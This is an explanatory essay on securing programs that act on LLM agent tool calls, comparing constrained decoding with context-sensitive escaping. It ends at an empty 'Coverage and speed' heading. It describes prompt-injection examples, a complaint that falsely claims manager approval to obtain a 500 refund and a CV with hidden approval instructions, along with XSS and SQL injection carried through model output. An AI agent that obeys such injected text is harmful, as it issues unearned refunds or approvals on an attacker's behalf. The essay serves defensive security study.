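# Constrained decoding compared with context-sensitive escaping as a defence for programs that run on agent output

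## How programs act on what an agent writes

Constrained decoding restricts a language model to text that fits a given grammar. Context-sensitive escaping comes from web programming, where a program rewrites a stranger's text before putting it into a page, so that the browser displays the text instead of running it as code. Escaping each value according to where it appears in the page did much to reduce cross-site scripting, an attack in which a stranger's text runs as code in someone else's browser. Developers now face a problem that looks similar when programs act on a language model's output, and constrained decoding seems like a natural defence.

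### From tokens to tool calls

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This loop only produces text, so another program has to carry out any action, such as looking up an order or sending an email.

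An agent is a language model that acts by asking a program to run tools for it. A tool is any operation the program offers. The examples in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* include fetching the weather, reading a customer's account details and refunding a lost order. A tool call is the request, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the corresponding page for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

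Most tool calls are written in JSON, a plain-text notation that puts named fields and their values between curly brackets. The developer gives the model a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a tool expects and the values each may take. OpenAI's sample weather tool has two fields. The location may be any string, while the units must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit", and the schema requires both fields and permits no others. A comment in the schema asks for a city and a country in the location field, but this is only advice to the model, and any other text would also satisfy the schema.

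A model can also write calls that don't follow the schema unless something enforces it. OpenAI distinguishes "best effort" calls from a strict mode, in which calls reliably follow the schema. Strict mode relies on structured output, the feature through which model providers offer constrained decoding. In constrained decoding, before the model chooses each token, software rules out every token that could not lead to an allowed output. Developers can also replace the schema with their own grammar. If they use neither, the tool receives whatever string the model writes.

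*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and perhaps documents found by a search. It may reason in writing before it generates a tool call. The surrounding system then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing the next call.

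The consuming program, which is ordinary software, parses the JSON of a tool call into fields and passes the values to the function that matches the tool's name. That function may use them to build a database query, a web request or a file. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that developers define and run themselves. So the developer usually decides what happens to each value after parsing. The model has no access to that code, but it receives the tool's schema before the call and the result afterwards.

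### A shop's support agent

Suppose that an online shop lets an agent handle complaints. The agent reads a customer's message and writes a single call, such as this one:

```json
{
  "action": "refund",
  "order_id": "A-20417",
  "amount": 35,
  "note": "Kettle arrived with a cracked lid."
}
```

The shop's program does something different with each of the four fields.

| Field | What the schema allows | Where the value goes |
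|---|---|---|
| action | refund, replace or close | selects the procedure that the program runs |
| order_id | the order's identifier | into a database query |
| amount | a whole number from 0 to 500 | sets the sum to refund |
| note | any text | onto a web page that staff read |

Several programs therefore read parts of this call, each by its own rules. The JSON parser reads the whole call. The database engine then reads the order number as part of a query, and the browser of whoever is on shift reads the note as part of a web page. A valid JSON string can contain characters that have a special meaning in a query or on a web page. The JSON parser processes the string the same way regardless of how a browser will later interpret it.

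OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the program already has. Its example is a refund tool that takes no order number, because the customer has already picked the order from a menu and the program can supply the number. The shop here cannot do this, because its customers write in by email and the model has to copy the order number out of the complaint. The model will often copy the customer's words into the note as well. In both cases, the model puts a stranger's text where another program will interpret it.

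### Code injection and prompt injection

Code injection is an attack that makes a program execute text it was given as data. Cross-site scripting is code injection in a browser. Suppose a customer's complaint to the shop includes a line of code between script tags, which mark code in a web page. The line only opens a small box reading "hello". The agent summarises the complaint in a note and quotes the customer exactly. If the staff page inserts the note unchanged, the browser treats the text between the tags as part of the page's own code and opens the box. This script is harmless, but any other script in the same position would also run inside a page that only staff should be able to use.

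The order number can also be used to attack a database. This is called SQL injection, after the language used to write database queries. If a program pastes the order number straight into a query, a cleverly written value can change what the query does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says both attacks happen because the system treats data as an instruction. The remedies keep the two apart. With a parameterised query, for example, the program sends the query and the value separately, so the database engine can never interpret the value as an instruction, whatever it contains. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old. David C says it peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults.

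The model made no mistake in the "hello" case. A careful clerk who pasted the customer's words into the same form would have triggered the same script.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the developer meant the model to read as data changes what the model does. In the shop, a customer might end a complaint about a kettle by claiming that the manager has already approved a refund of 500 for the order, and the agent might then write a call for that refund.

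The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C uses it for what happens when developers combine their own instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary had separated them. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. Wang and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, in which the malicious text comes from the user, from indirect ones, in which it is in something the agent retrieves, such as a web page. Of the 37 attack papers they collected up to October 2025, they count 17 on direct attacks and 20 on indirect ones. Their model of an agent generally treats the user's own prompt as trusted, which makes sense for a personal assistant but much less for a shop that answers email from anyone, since a customer's message may contain the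 attack.

David C thinks it is dangerous to treat prompt injection as another form of code injection, as he reports many people with a background in web security do, because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Whether or not he is right, the two attacks work differently in the shop example. Code injection exploits a parser, as when a browser runs quoted text as code, whereas prompt injection changes what the model writes. When the agent writes its refund of 500, every parser downstream reads the call correctly. The JSON is well formed, 500 is within the permitted range, the order exists, and the note may be a polite sentence about a kettle. Escaping that note for the staff page would be good practice, but it would not prevent the loss.

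An attacker can also chain the two, first steering the model and then exploiting the parser. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models, describes a web application in which a crafted prompt leads the model to return a script that then runs in a victim's browser. Escaping the model's output would stop the second step, because the browser would display the script as harmless text. The model would remain just as easy to steer, which matters if it can do anything besides write text for a page.

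### Model output as untrusted input

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security, defines improper output handling as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it reaches other components. Because whoever writes the prompt can influence the output, OWASP compares passing that output to another system to "providing users indirect access to additional functionality". In the shop, a customer with no access to the order database can still choose some of the characters in a query to it.

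OWASP warns that a program that passes model output to a system shell may run an attacker's commands. Similarly, a browser may run JavaScript written by the model, and a database may execute its SQL. OWASP also lists risks for file paths and email templates. Most of the recommended defences are already used by web developers to handle human input. They include parameterised queries for databases and encoding suited to the output's destination, such as HTML encoding for a web page or SQL escaping for a query. The general rule is to treat the model "as any other user".

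Those quotations come from the 2025 edition. The current edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August, moves the entry from fifth place to tenth and last, while prompt injection stays first. Invicti, a security vendor, attributes the lower rank to the other risks becoming more urgent. According to its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry's scope grew to include terminals that interpret control sequences in model output and programs that automatically fetch external resources the output refers to.

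The ranking is a rough measure. Three quarters of its weight comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The project's leads call this a "defense effect" because, in their view, teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but it also seems possible that databases of software vulnerabilities are a poor place to look for an attack that makes a model write the wrong thing without leaving any broken code behind.

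Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), another vendor's summary, explains that OWASP's entry on improper output handling covers the unsafe use of a model's output, while validation of the model's input belongs under prompt injection. A browser that runs the customer's "hello" script is therefore an output-handling problem, whereas the unearned refund of 500 starts with an input problem, a message that the model should not have acted on.

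The advice to treat the model as any other user covers the first case well, since web developers know how to keep a user's text from turning into code. It is harder to apply to the refund. Customers can't grant themselves refunds by typing into an ordinary web form, because the form gives them no authority over refunds. The agent has that authority because the shop gave it the refund tool so that clerks wouldn't have to issue refunds themselves. David C points out that when a system calls tools based on a model's output, the worst case is whatever would happen if an attacker had direct access to those tools. For the shop, the worst case is that customers can issue themselves refunds of up to 500.

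A second kind of guidance therefore covers permission rather than characters. *Tool calling*, UC San Diego's documentation for its own developers, warns that "The model does not authorize an action". It tells them to check every argument and the user's permission before running a function, and to require the user's approval before an action changes data or sends information. If the "user" in the shop is the customer, their approval of their own refund is no safeguard, and the check has to come from the shop's records or its staff.

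Constrained decoding acts earlier than any of these defences, while the model is still writing. A grammar for the shop's calls could restrict the action to one of three words and the amount to its range, but allow any text in the note. Which of the two attacks, if either, can a grammar stop?

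## What context-sensitive escaping guarantees, and on what assumptions

The right way to escape a customer's words for the shop's staff page depends on their output context, the place in the page where they appear.

### One name in three places

Suppose the shop has a business customer called O'Reilly & Sons. The staff page shows the name in a sentence, uses it in a link that searches for past orders, and stores it in a script. The developer writes the page as a template, which is fixed text with gaps that the program fills in for each customer. Double curly brackets mark the gaps.

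```html
<p>Complaint from {{name}}</p>
<a href="/orders?customer={{name}}">Past orders</a>
<script>var customer = '{{name}}';</script>
```

The browser reads each line by different rules, so each needs a different version of the name.

| Where the name goes | What could go wrong | What the page should contain |
|---|---|---|
| the sentence | in HTML, an ampersand can begin a code for a special character | `O'Reilly &amp; Sons` |
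| the link | in an address, an ampersand begins a new search term | `O%27Reilly%20%26%20Sons` |
| the script | an apostrophe ends the string | `O\x27Reilly \x26 Sons` |

HTML escaping works in the sentence but fails in the link. It turns the ampersand into `&amp;`, which the browser turns back into a plain ampersand before following the link, so the search looks for "O'Reilly" alone. In the script, an unescaped apostrophe ends the string early, and the browser tries to parse the rest of the name as code. An honest customer's name would only break the page, but an attacker could enter a name with working code after the apostrophe.

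*Package template*, the documentation for a template library in the programming language Go, shows one line of text inserted into seven contexts, with seven different results. The line begins with the name O'Reilly and contains a pair of HTML tags. In an eighth context, the start of a link address, the library replaces the text with a harmless placeholder. Escaping special characters doesn't help there, because the prefix "javascript:" is made of ordinary letters and makes a browser run the rest of the address as code. The program has to check the address against a list of acceptable prefixes. The word "left" passes unchanged through all ten contexts in which the documentation tries it, so a developer who tests only with such simple text may never notice that the program uses the wrong escaping function.

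Django, a widely used web framework, applies the same HTML escaping function to every value by default. *DjangoChecker* (Steinhauser and Tůma, 2019) tested eight mature Django applications with a tool that recorded which functions each value had passed through, then parsed the finished page to see where the value had landed. Seven of the eight had flaws. The tool found 85 faulty paths from an input to a page, and in 78 of them the application had used the HTML function where something else was needed. Web addresses accounted for 68, more than half of them in a single application. Many of the 85 were not exploitable, but the researchers found a way to run arbitrary scripts through at least 26. Three other scanners they tried on the same applications found none of the 78.

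### Letting the template choose the function

In March 2009 Google announced Auto-Escape, which chooses the escaping function for the developer. The announcement showed a short template with four gaps, for a colour, a user name, an account address and a user number, each of which needs a different escaping method. Google argued that a large application has so many templates that developers will make mistakes and security reviewers will struggle to find them.

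An automatic escaper begins by parsing the template before any customer data arrives. It can trust this text because the developer wrote it. The parser reads it roughly as a browser would and works out, at each gap, whether the browser would be in the middle of a sentence, an address, a script string or something else. The escaper then attaches the function that matches. Go's library does this too. Given the following line, in which a dot stands for the value,

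```html
<a href="/search?q={{.}}">{{.}}</a>
```

it produces this one:

```html
<a href="/search?q={{. | urlescaper | attrescaper}}">{{. | htmlescaper}}</a>
```

The first gap gets two functions because the browser decodes that text twice, once as part of an HTML tag and again as part of an address. The library chooses all three functions before it sees any value, so nothing a customer types can affect the choice.

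The method is simple when the template is a straight run of text, but most real templates contain conditions, loops and calls to other templates, which Auto-Escape did not handle. In *Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers*, Samuel, Saxena and Song (2011) extended the method to such templates and built it into Closure Templates, the templating system used in Gmail and Google Docs. They use "sanitisation" to mean escaping and filtering together.

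The running example is a template that shows a contact's picture. If the contact has a name, the template builds the picture's address from a slash, the name, some fixed text and a link that somebody has supplied, which ends up in the query part of the address. If the contact has no name, the link is the whole address, and the program must check its prefix. So the same variable needs different functions depending on a condition that the program evaluates only at run time. The template also prints the name again after the picture, as ordinary text.

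Samuel and colleagues require three properties of an automatic escaper. *No over-sanitisation* means rewriting only the untrusted parts of the output. In the picture template, escaping the finished address could remove the developer's own slashes and question mark and break the link. *Context-sensitive sanitisation* means that, on every path through the template, each untrusted value passes through a function that matches the value's context. *Context restriction* means that developers cannot put untrusted values anywhere that lacks a matching function. The paper's example of a placement to forbid is an unquoted value inside text that a script passes to `eval`, which runs a string as JavaScript code.

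### Types that record a context

Samuel and colleagues get these properties by using context type qualifiers. A type qualifier is a label that a compiler adds to a value's ordinary type, such as "string", so that it can check an additional property. Here the label, written c₁ ↪ c₂, records the context in which a piece of text may safely begin (c₁) and the context the browser is in after reading it (c₂). For instance, the fixed text `<a href="` has the label "ordinary text ↪ start of an address".

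The compiler works out the labels of fixed text by parsing it. Every untrusted value starts with the label UNSAFE, and the type rules forbid a template to print an UNSAFE value or join it to other text. Only a function that matches the transition c₁ ↪ c₂ can change the label from UNSAFE to c₁ ↪ c₂. Two further rules do most of the work:

- If text *e* has the label c₁ ↪ c₂ and text *f* has the label c₂ ↪ c₃, then *e* followed by *f* has the label c₁ ↪ c₃.
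- If the page so far ends in context c₁, the template may print only text whose label begins with c₁. After printing text labelled c₁ ↪ c₂, the page is in context c₂.

A template fails to compile if it puts a value escaped for a sentence into a script string, because the value's label is incompatible with the string's.

Developers never write these labels. The compiler inserts a possible conversion before each print statement, wherever a template joins text or passes a value to another template, and wherever two branches meet. It leaves the label of each conversion blank at first, then goes through the template statement by statement, choosing labels that satisfy every rule and backtracking when a choice fails. It turns conversions that start from UNSAFE into calls to escaping functions in the compiled program and removes the rest.

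A template may open a picture tag in one branch of a condition and a plain block of text in the other, then insert the same value after either branch. No single context label is right for that value. Samuel and colleagues' compiler records the set of possible contexts, and the program parses that part of the page when it runs. Go's library instead rejects the template with an error message and suggests moving the two contexts into separate branches. If a template is called from several contexts, their compiler makes a separate copy for each.

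The paper includes a sketch of a proof that the rules are sound. When a template satisfies them, each step of the running program either keeps every value consistent with its label or stops with an error.

### What the evaluation measured

Samuel and colleagues tested the compiler on 1,035 templates from Google's commercial applications, about 21,000 lines that developers had written before the system existed. They switched off all the existing escaping and had the compiler redo it. The compiler analysed all the templates in 1.3 seconds and needed no changes to any of them. Eleven templates required copies, which raised the number of places that print untrusted data from 1,224 to 1,348. The compiler assigned a single context to all but nine of these. For those nine, the team used one function that was safe in every possible context, because this version did not yet include run-time parsing.

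The HTML function alone would have been enough at 982 of the 1,348 places, or roughly 73%. At 231 of the remaining 366, the compiler applied a filter for addresses and then HTML escaping. It used eight other treatments for the rest.

The paper reports that its method protected all 1,348. This shows that the compiler found a function to match the context it inferred in each place, which is weaker evidence of safety than surviving an attack. Better evidence comes from a comparison with the escaping that Google's developers had added by hand and its security staff had audited. The two agreed in all but 21 cases, where the developers' function was also safe but escaped more than it needed to.

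The rival way to find contexts was to parse each page as the program produced it. The paper gives these times, in milliseconds, for producing the templates' output:

| | No escaping | HTML function everywhere | Parsing at run time | Samuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 9 | 227 | 234 | 406 | 234 |
| Firefox 3.6 | 395 | 433 | 2,074 | 433 |
| Safari 5 | 190 | 195 | 550 | 196 |
| Java on a server | 431 | 431 | 2,972 | 431 |

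In the browsers, the new method took 3% to 9.6% longer than no escaping, about the same as using the HTML function everywhere. On the server, it added no measurable time. The paper reports that parsing at run time added between 78% and 510%, although its server timings imply an increase closer to 590%. These templates do little except join strings, so a complete application, which also waits for databases and networks, would slow down by a smaller percentage.

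### What escaping preserves

So far "safe" has meant that the browser treats a value as data. In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, Su and Wassermann (2006) gave what they call the first formal definition of the attack that escaping prevents. They start from the parse tree, which a parser builds to show how the parts of a text fit together. The tree for a database query might have a node for the whole condition, with a comparison node below it and nodes for a column name and a number below the comparison.

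Let U be the set of node types that the developer allows a user to supply, such as numbers and the contents of strings. A query is an injection attack if both of these hold:

- the query has a valid parse tree;
- some piece of user input in the query does not form the complete text under a single node of a type in U.

A legitimate input fills one permitted node of the query's parse tree and doesn't change the rest. Su and Wassermann describe an attack that does, on a shop page that lists a customer's stored card numbers. The page escapes quotation marks in the customer's name and in the chosen card type. This protects the name, which the query puts in quotes, but not the card type, which is an unquoted number. An attacker can enter a number followed by "or" and a condition that is always true, with no quotation marks, and the query then returns every card number in the database. In the resulting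 parse tree, the "or" joins the attacker's condition to the developer's comparison, and no single node covers exactly what the attacker typed.

Cross-site scripting fits the same definition. In the paper's example, an attacker submits an item to an auction site, and the first character of the item's text closes a tag that the site's page opened. The input therefore extends beyond its place in the tree.

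Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in SQLCheck, a program that inspects queries instead of rewriting values. It puts marks around each input and tracks them until the query is complete, then parses the query with an extended grammar. For each permitted node type *u*, this grammar adds a symbol *uᵃ* with the rule *uᵃ* → *u* | ⟨*u*⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the marks. The marks can appear nowhere else. If the marked query parses, SQLCheck removes the marks and sends the query on. Otherwise it blocks the query. Su and Wassermann prove that SQLCheck blocks all attacks under their definition and all invalid queries, and nothing else.

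The evaluation of SQLCheck covered five web applications, each in a PHP and a Java version. For each language, SQLCheck blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query. This result was expected from the proof, so the test mainly checks the implementation. An independent group supplied the attacks but did not write them to defeat SQLCheck, and the paper acknowledges that someone who guessed the marks could get past it.

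Ray and Ligatti (2012), in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, found cases where this definition gives the wrong answer. For example, if a page asks for a PIN and the attacker enters a function call (a name followed by a pair of brackets), the whole input sits under one node of the parse tree. SQLCheck can accept it, yet the database will run the function. The definition also raises false alarms. An application might take a file name and an extension from a user and join them with a dot inside one string. Neither input fills the string's node by itself, so SQLCheck reports an attack although the user has supplied only data.

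Ray and Ligatti acknowledge that a developer could exclude function calls from U, but they doubt that developers would know exactly which node types to exclude. They also show that in their simplified version of SQL, no choice of U separates code from data. For example, the number 40 is data in a comparison but code when it sets the width of a new column.

Their own definition uses the idea of a closed value, a term that is already fully evaluated and contains no variables still to be filled in. Numbers and quoted strings are closed values, while function calls and column names are not. A character counts as code if it lies outside every closed value in the program. A code-injection attack then occurs when an application outputs a program *p* for which

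∃*i* : tainted(*p*[*i*]) ∧ Code(*p*, *i*),

that is, when at least one character copied from an untrusted source is used as code. The function call now counts as an attack, and the file name does not.

The definition ignores what the programmer intended. A tool such as phpMyAdmin exists to let users type database commands, and the definition counts every such command as a code injection. Ray and Ligatti defend this by analogy with memory safety, where a violation still counts if the programmer committed it on purpose. They also prove that an application is open to attack if it always copies some untrusted input unchanged into a program in their simplified SQL. Escaping avoids this result because it changes the input.

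Harm can also come from data alone. If someone puts the value TRUE where a query expects a password, the database may report a type error and the application may fail, even though no code has entered the query. The project page of Cetin, Ray and Ligatti, *Defining Code and Noncode Injection Attacks*, lists later work that also covers attacks of this kind. The 500 in the shop's unearned refund is a closed value too, so the 2012 definition classes it as data, regardless of who persuaded the agent to write it.

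Template systems aim for something close to Su and Wassermann's version. Samuel and colleagues use it to define when an escaping function is correct. Whatever string goes in, the result must parse from the starting context to the expected final one and create only the kinds of structure that the application's policy permits. Go's documentation describes the same aim from the developer's side: when a template's author writes a tag, "the browser will interpret the corresponding portion of the output as a tag", whatever the untrusted values contain. It also promises that only code written by the template's author will run.

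### Three assumptions and a condition

The guarantee of Samuel and colleagues depends on three assumptions, which they state openly.

1. **The template parses the same way everywhere.** Its fixed text follows one standard grammar, and the major browsers all read that text as the grammar predicts.
2. **A correct function exists for each known context.** Developers know in which contexts applications place untrusted values, and somebody has supplied a working escaping function for each.
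3. **The output goes only where the template's author intended.** Code outside the template does not alter the text or pass it to a program that reads it by other rules.

The compiler partly enforces the grammar assumption by rejecting any template whose fixed text doesn't fit the grammar. But it still relies on the browser to parse according to that grammar, and the authors note that browsers have parsing quirks.

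The compiler relies on the escaping functions being correct and does not check them. The Closure version had 20 of them, and Samuel and colleagues treat writing functions that work in every major browser as a separate research problem. An error in one function would affect every page that used it, but a team can test 20 functions far more thoroughly than 1,348 separate decisions by developers.

The assumption about where the output goes is the easiest to break by accident. Steinhauser and Tůma describe a template that places a visitor's text in a script string, which the script then inserts into the page as HTML. The browser reads the text first as script and then as HTML, so the value needs the HTML escaping function followed by the script one. A template compiler that tracks context only as far as the script string would apply the script function alone. Samuel and colleagues leave such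 problems to other tools that check the surrounding code.

These guarantees also require the program to distinguish trusted characters from untrusted ones. A template keeps them separate because the developer's text is in the template itself and everyone else's is inserted into the gaps. Once a program joins the two into one string, the string no longer shows which characters came from the developer. Su and Wassermann needed their marks for this reason, and Ray and Ligatti have to assume that some mechanism tracks untrusted characters through the application, which they call difficult to implement.

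### From escaped strings to typed values

Automatic escaping also needs a way to make exceptions. A user's profile may contain bold text and links that the page should display as formatting, and escaping would show the tags instead. Early systems let the developer switch escaping off for that part of the page. In *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014), Kern describes how this goes wrong at a photo-sharing site. The developer assumes that the profile contains only simple formatting, because the site's editor produces nothing else. An attacker bypasses the editor and sends a script straight to the server, which doesn't check the profile's contents.

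Google's remedy was to forbid the switch and use a value's type to decide whether to escape it. A SafeHtml value is an object that wraps a string and marks it as unable to run an attacker's script when a page uses it as HTML. SafeUrl is the equivalent for link addresses. A template leaves a SafeHtml value unescaped in HTML text and escapes any ordinary string. In general, a program can't tell whether a string is safe by examining it, since that may depend on where the string came from. Only a few small libraries may therefore create these values, for example by running the profile through a filter that removes scripts, and the rest of the application can only pass them along. Security staff review each place where code converts a plain string directly to one of these types.

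The company also stopped developers from calling the browser functions that interpret strings as HTML. Developers have to use replacements that either accept only typed values or check the string first. This covers cases that templates miss, such as a script that inserts its own string into the page.

One of Google's largest applications, with more than 1,000 templates, moved to strict automatic escaping in early 2013. Its developers recorded 31 cross-site scripting bugs in 2012 and four in the year to mid-2014, none of them in the first half of 2014. A second application of similar size, still partway through the change, went from 21 to nine. Kern calls these figures anecdotal, because bug counts also depend on the size of the code and the training of its developers, and there was no comparison group. Still, the fall from 31 to four is large, and strict escaping is a plausible cause because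 it made the usual mistakes impossible to write in most of the code.

Google then extended the rules to all its JavaScript and to TypeScript, its typed variant. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern (2021) describe applying the rules for more than two years, with tens of thousands of engineers. The compiler rejects any direct use of a dangerous browser function, and developers who need an exception must ask a security expert. Such requests were rare relative to the amount of code. They report that the policy contributed significantly to a fall in cross-site scripting bugs across the company.

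Compilers can only check code that passes through them. Trusted Types moves the check into the browser. On pages that enable it, functions that could run text as code reject plain strings and accept only typed values. *A Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security* (Weichselbaum, 2024), a talk on Google's practice, recommends using Trusted Types with a strict Content Security Policy, which specifies the scripts a browser may run on a site. A page can still turn a bad string into a typed value if the conversion code is wrong, so that code needs the same careful review as SafeHtml's libraries.

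## How constrained decoding works and what it guarantees

An escaping function rewrites a value that already exists. Constrained decoding instead limits what the model can write in the first place.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) described constrained decoding for any model whose next-token probabilities a developer can access, and noted that commercial services such as OpenAI's did not then give developers that access. In the same year, Willard and Louf described a library called Outlines. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains that Outlines turns a JSON schema into a finite-state machine. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now use constrained decoding for structured output.

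### Building the mask

A finite-state machine is a list of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives. In the shop's schema, the action must be refund, replace or close. After "re", the machine is in a state where "f" leads towards refund and "p" towards replace. No other letter leads to an allowed word.

The software builds this machine from the schema before the model starts writing. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop that follows, which runs once per token:

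1. The software moves the machine to the state that matches the text so far.
2. It marks every token in the model's vocabulary with a 1 or a 0. A token gets a 1 if at least one allowed output begins with the text so far followed by that token. These marks are the mask.
3. The model assigns a probability to every token, as it always does.
4. The software sets the probability of each token marked 0 to zero, scales up the others until they add up to one again, and picks a token.

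The loop ends when the software picks the end marker, a special token that the mask allows only when the text is already a complete output. As a formula, the new probability of a token *t* after the text *x* is

p′(*t* | *x*) = p(*t* | *x*) m(*t*) / Σₛ p(*s* | *x*) m(*s*),

where p is the model's own probability, m is the mask, and the sum runs over every token *s* in the vocabulary.

Suppose the agent has just opened the action field, and suppose for simplicity that each possible word is a single token.

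| Next token | Model's probability | Mask | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 |
| replace | 0.15 | 1 | 0.30 |
| close | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Sorry | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities of the three allowed words add up to 0.50, so each one doubles after masking. Masking keeps the proportions among the allowed tokens, so "refund" stays twice as likely as "replace". The other half of the probability was on declining, which the schema had no option for. The shop's program will most likely receive the word "refund", with no record in the call that the model's most likely next word was an apology.

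The shop could add a fourth action that passes the complaint to a member of staff. OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Structured outputs*, gives similar advice. It warns that a model may make up values to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model in the prompt what to return in such cases.

Many agents can also decline in plain text before a call begins. XGrammar-2, an engine that Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) built for agents, lets the model write ordinary text until it writes the tag that opens a call to a tool, then switches to that tool's grammar. From that point until the call is complete, the model can give only the answers the schema allows.

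### Nested structures and tokens that cross boundaries

The shop's call is flat, with four fields and nothing nested inside them, so a finite-state machine can follow it. Suppose the shop sells gift boxes that can contain other gift boxes, and a call has to list everything in an order. After each closing bracket, the software must know how many boxes are still open. A finite-state machine can't keep that count if the boxes can nest to any depth, because it has a fixed number of states.

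The usual solution is a stack, a list that the software adds an entry to when a structure opens and removes that entry from when the structure closes. The top entry records the structure the model is currently writing, and the entries below it record the enclosing structures it still has to finish. A finite-state machine with a stack is called a pushdown automaton. It can follow any context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that may refer to each other and to themselves. Such grammars can describe JSON and most of SQL.

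A stack can grow without limit, so an engine can't prepare a mask for every possible stack in advance, and checking a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens from scratch at each step is slow. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found in *XGrammar*, the predecessor of XGrammar-2, that the top of the stack is enough to determine whether nearly all tokens are allowed. Their engine checks those tokens in advance. With a Llama 3.1 model and the JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens depended on the rest of the stack, and further analysis of the grammar reduced that number to 120.

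Tokens are difficult to handle when they cross a boundary in the grammar. A model's tokens are strings that occur often in ordinary text and code, and they need not match the symbols of any grammar. One token might contain a closing quotation mark followed by a closing curly bracket. The model's permission to write it after the shop's note depends on whether the note is the last field and on what the object sits inside. Other tokens stop partway through a symbol, as "re" does, or partway through a character, which is why XGrammar processes the text byte by byte.

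Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, note that a decoding engine must work out how the model's tokens line up with the grammar's symbols before it can guarantee anything. A mistake in this matching can make it allow a token that breaks the grammar or block one that fits.

### What a completed output guarantees

A grammar's language is the set of all complete texts it allows. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also defines a prefix language, which contains every beginning of a text in the language. The mask keeps the model's text in the prefix language at every step and allows the end marker only when the text is in the language itself. This guarantees that a completed output belongs to the grammar's language.

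The guarantee covers only completed output. JSON permits any amount of blank space between fields, so a model could write spaces forever without breaking the grammar. OpenAI warns that this can happen in JSON mode, an older feature that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, if the prompt doesn't also ask for JSON. The model may then produce blank space until it reaches its token limit.

Constrained decoding also doesn't guarantee which valid output the model will write. A call that refunds 35 and a call that refunds 500 are both valid under the shop's schema.

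### Limits in the providers' documentation

OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for Claude models, both list cases in which a response may not match the schema.

One is truncation, which can happen when a response reaches the maximum number of tokens the developer set. At OpenAI, a content filter can also cut a response short. The shop might receive a call that breaks off after a 3 in the amount field, when the model was about to write 35. A JSON parser should reject such a call, but a program that tries to repair broken JSON could read it as a refund of 3. Both providers report why a response ended, so the program can check this before parsing the call.

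The output may also fail to match the schema if Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, because the refusal takes precedence. The program still receives an ordinary success code, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. Both companies describe these mechanisms as being for safety refusals, so they may not give the model a way to return the apology in the example above. A model that merely doubts whether a customer deserves a refund may still have to choose one of the three words.

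The providers also enforce only parts of the JSON Schema standard, and those parts differ. For example, the shop limits refunds to 500. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values for numbers, except on models that a customer has fine-tuned. Anthropic's grammar supports neither, and Anthropic's service returns an error if a developer includes the limit in the schema. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by moving the limit into the field's description, where it serves only as advice to the model. Some then check the finished response against the original schema. With the others, the limit is enforced only if the shop's own program checks it.

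Even when a schema lists the allowed values, Anthropic does not guarantee that the output will match their capitalisation. A model may return "Conversation Topic 3" without any error when the schema lists only "Conversation topic 3". Strictly speaking, that output does not match the schema. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare such values.

Providers also limit the size and structure of schemas. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting, and requires every field to be present, though a field may be empty. Anthropic accepts some optional fields but no schema that refers to itself, which would rule out the nested gift boxes. The first request with a new schema is also slow, because the service has to compile the schema. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, warns that this can take up to about 90 seconds.

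If a developer only pastes the schema into the prompt, there is no mask, but the responses usually look the same, so prompting is easy to confuse with enforcement. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that turns on enforcement for each tool. A request can include at most 20 strict tools, and the company suggests saving them for cases where a violation would cause real problems. An agent with a hundred tools will therefore make some calls without a mask.

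*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three models on 115 tasks based on audio, first with the schema only in the prompt, then with the same prompt while the provider also enforced the schema. With enforcement, the share of responses that passed the benchmark's JSON check rose by almost ten percentage points for two Gemini models, to 96% and 87%, but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. None of the three reached 100%, which is a reason to keep validating responses even when the provider promises valid output. The share of correct values changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

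### Coverage and speed

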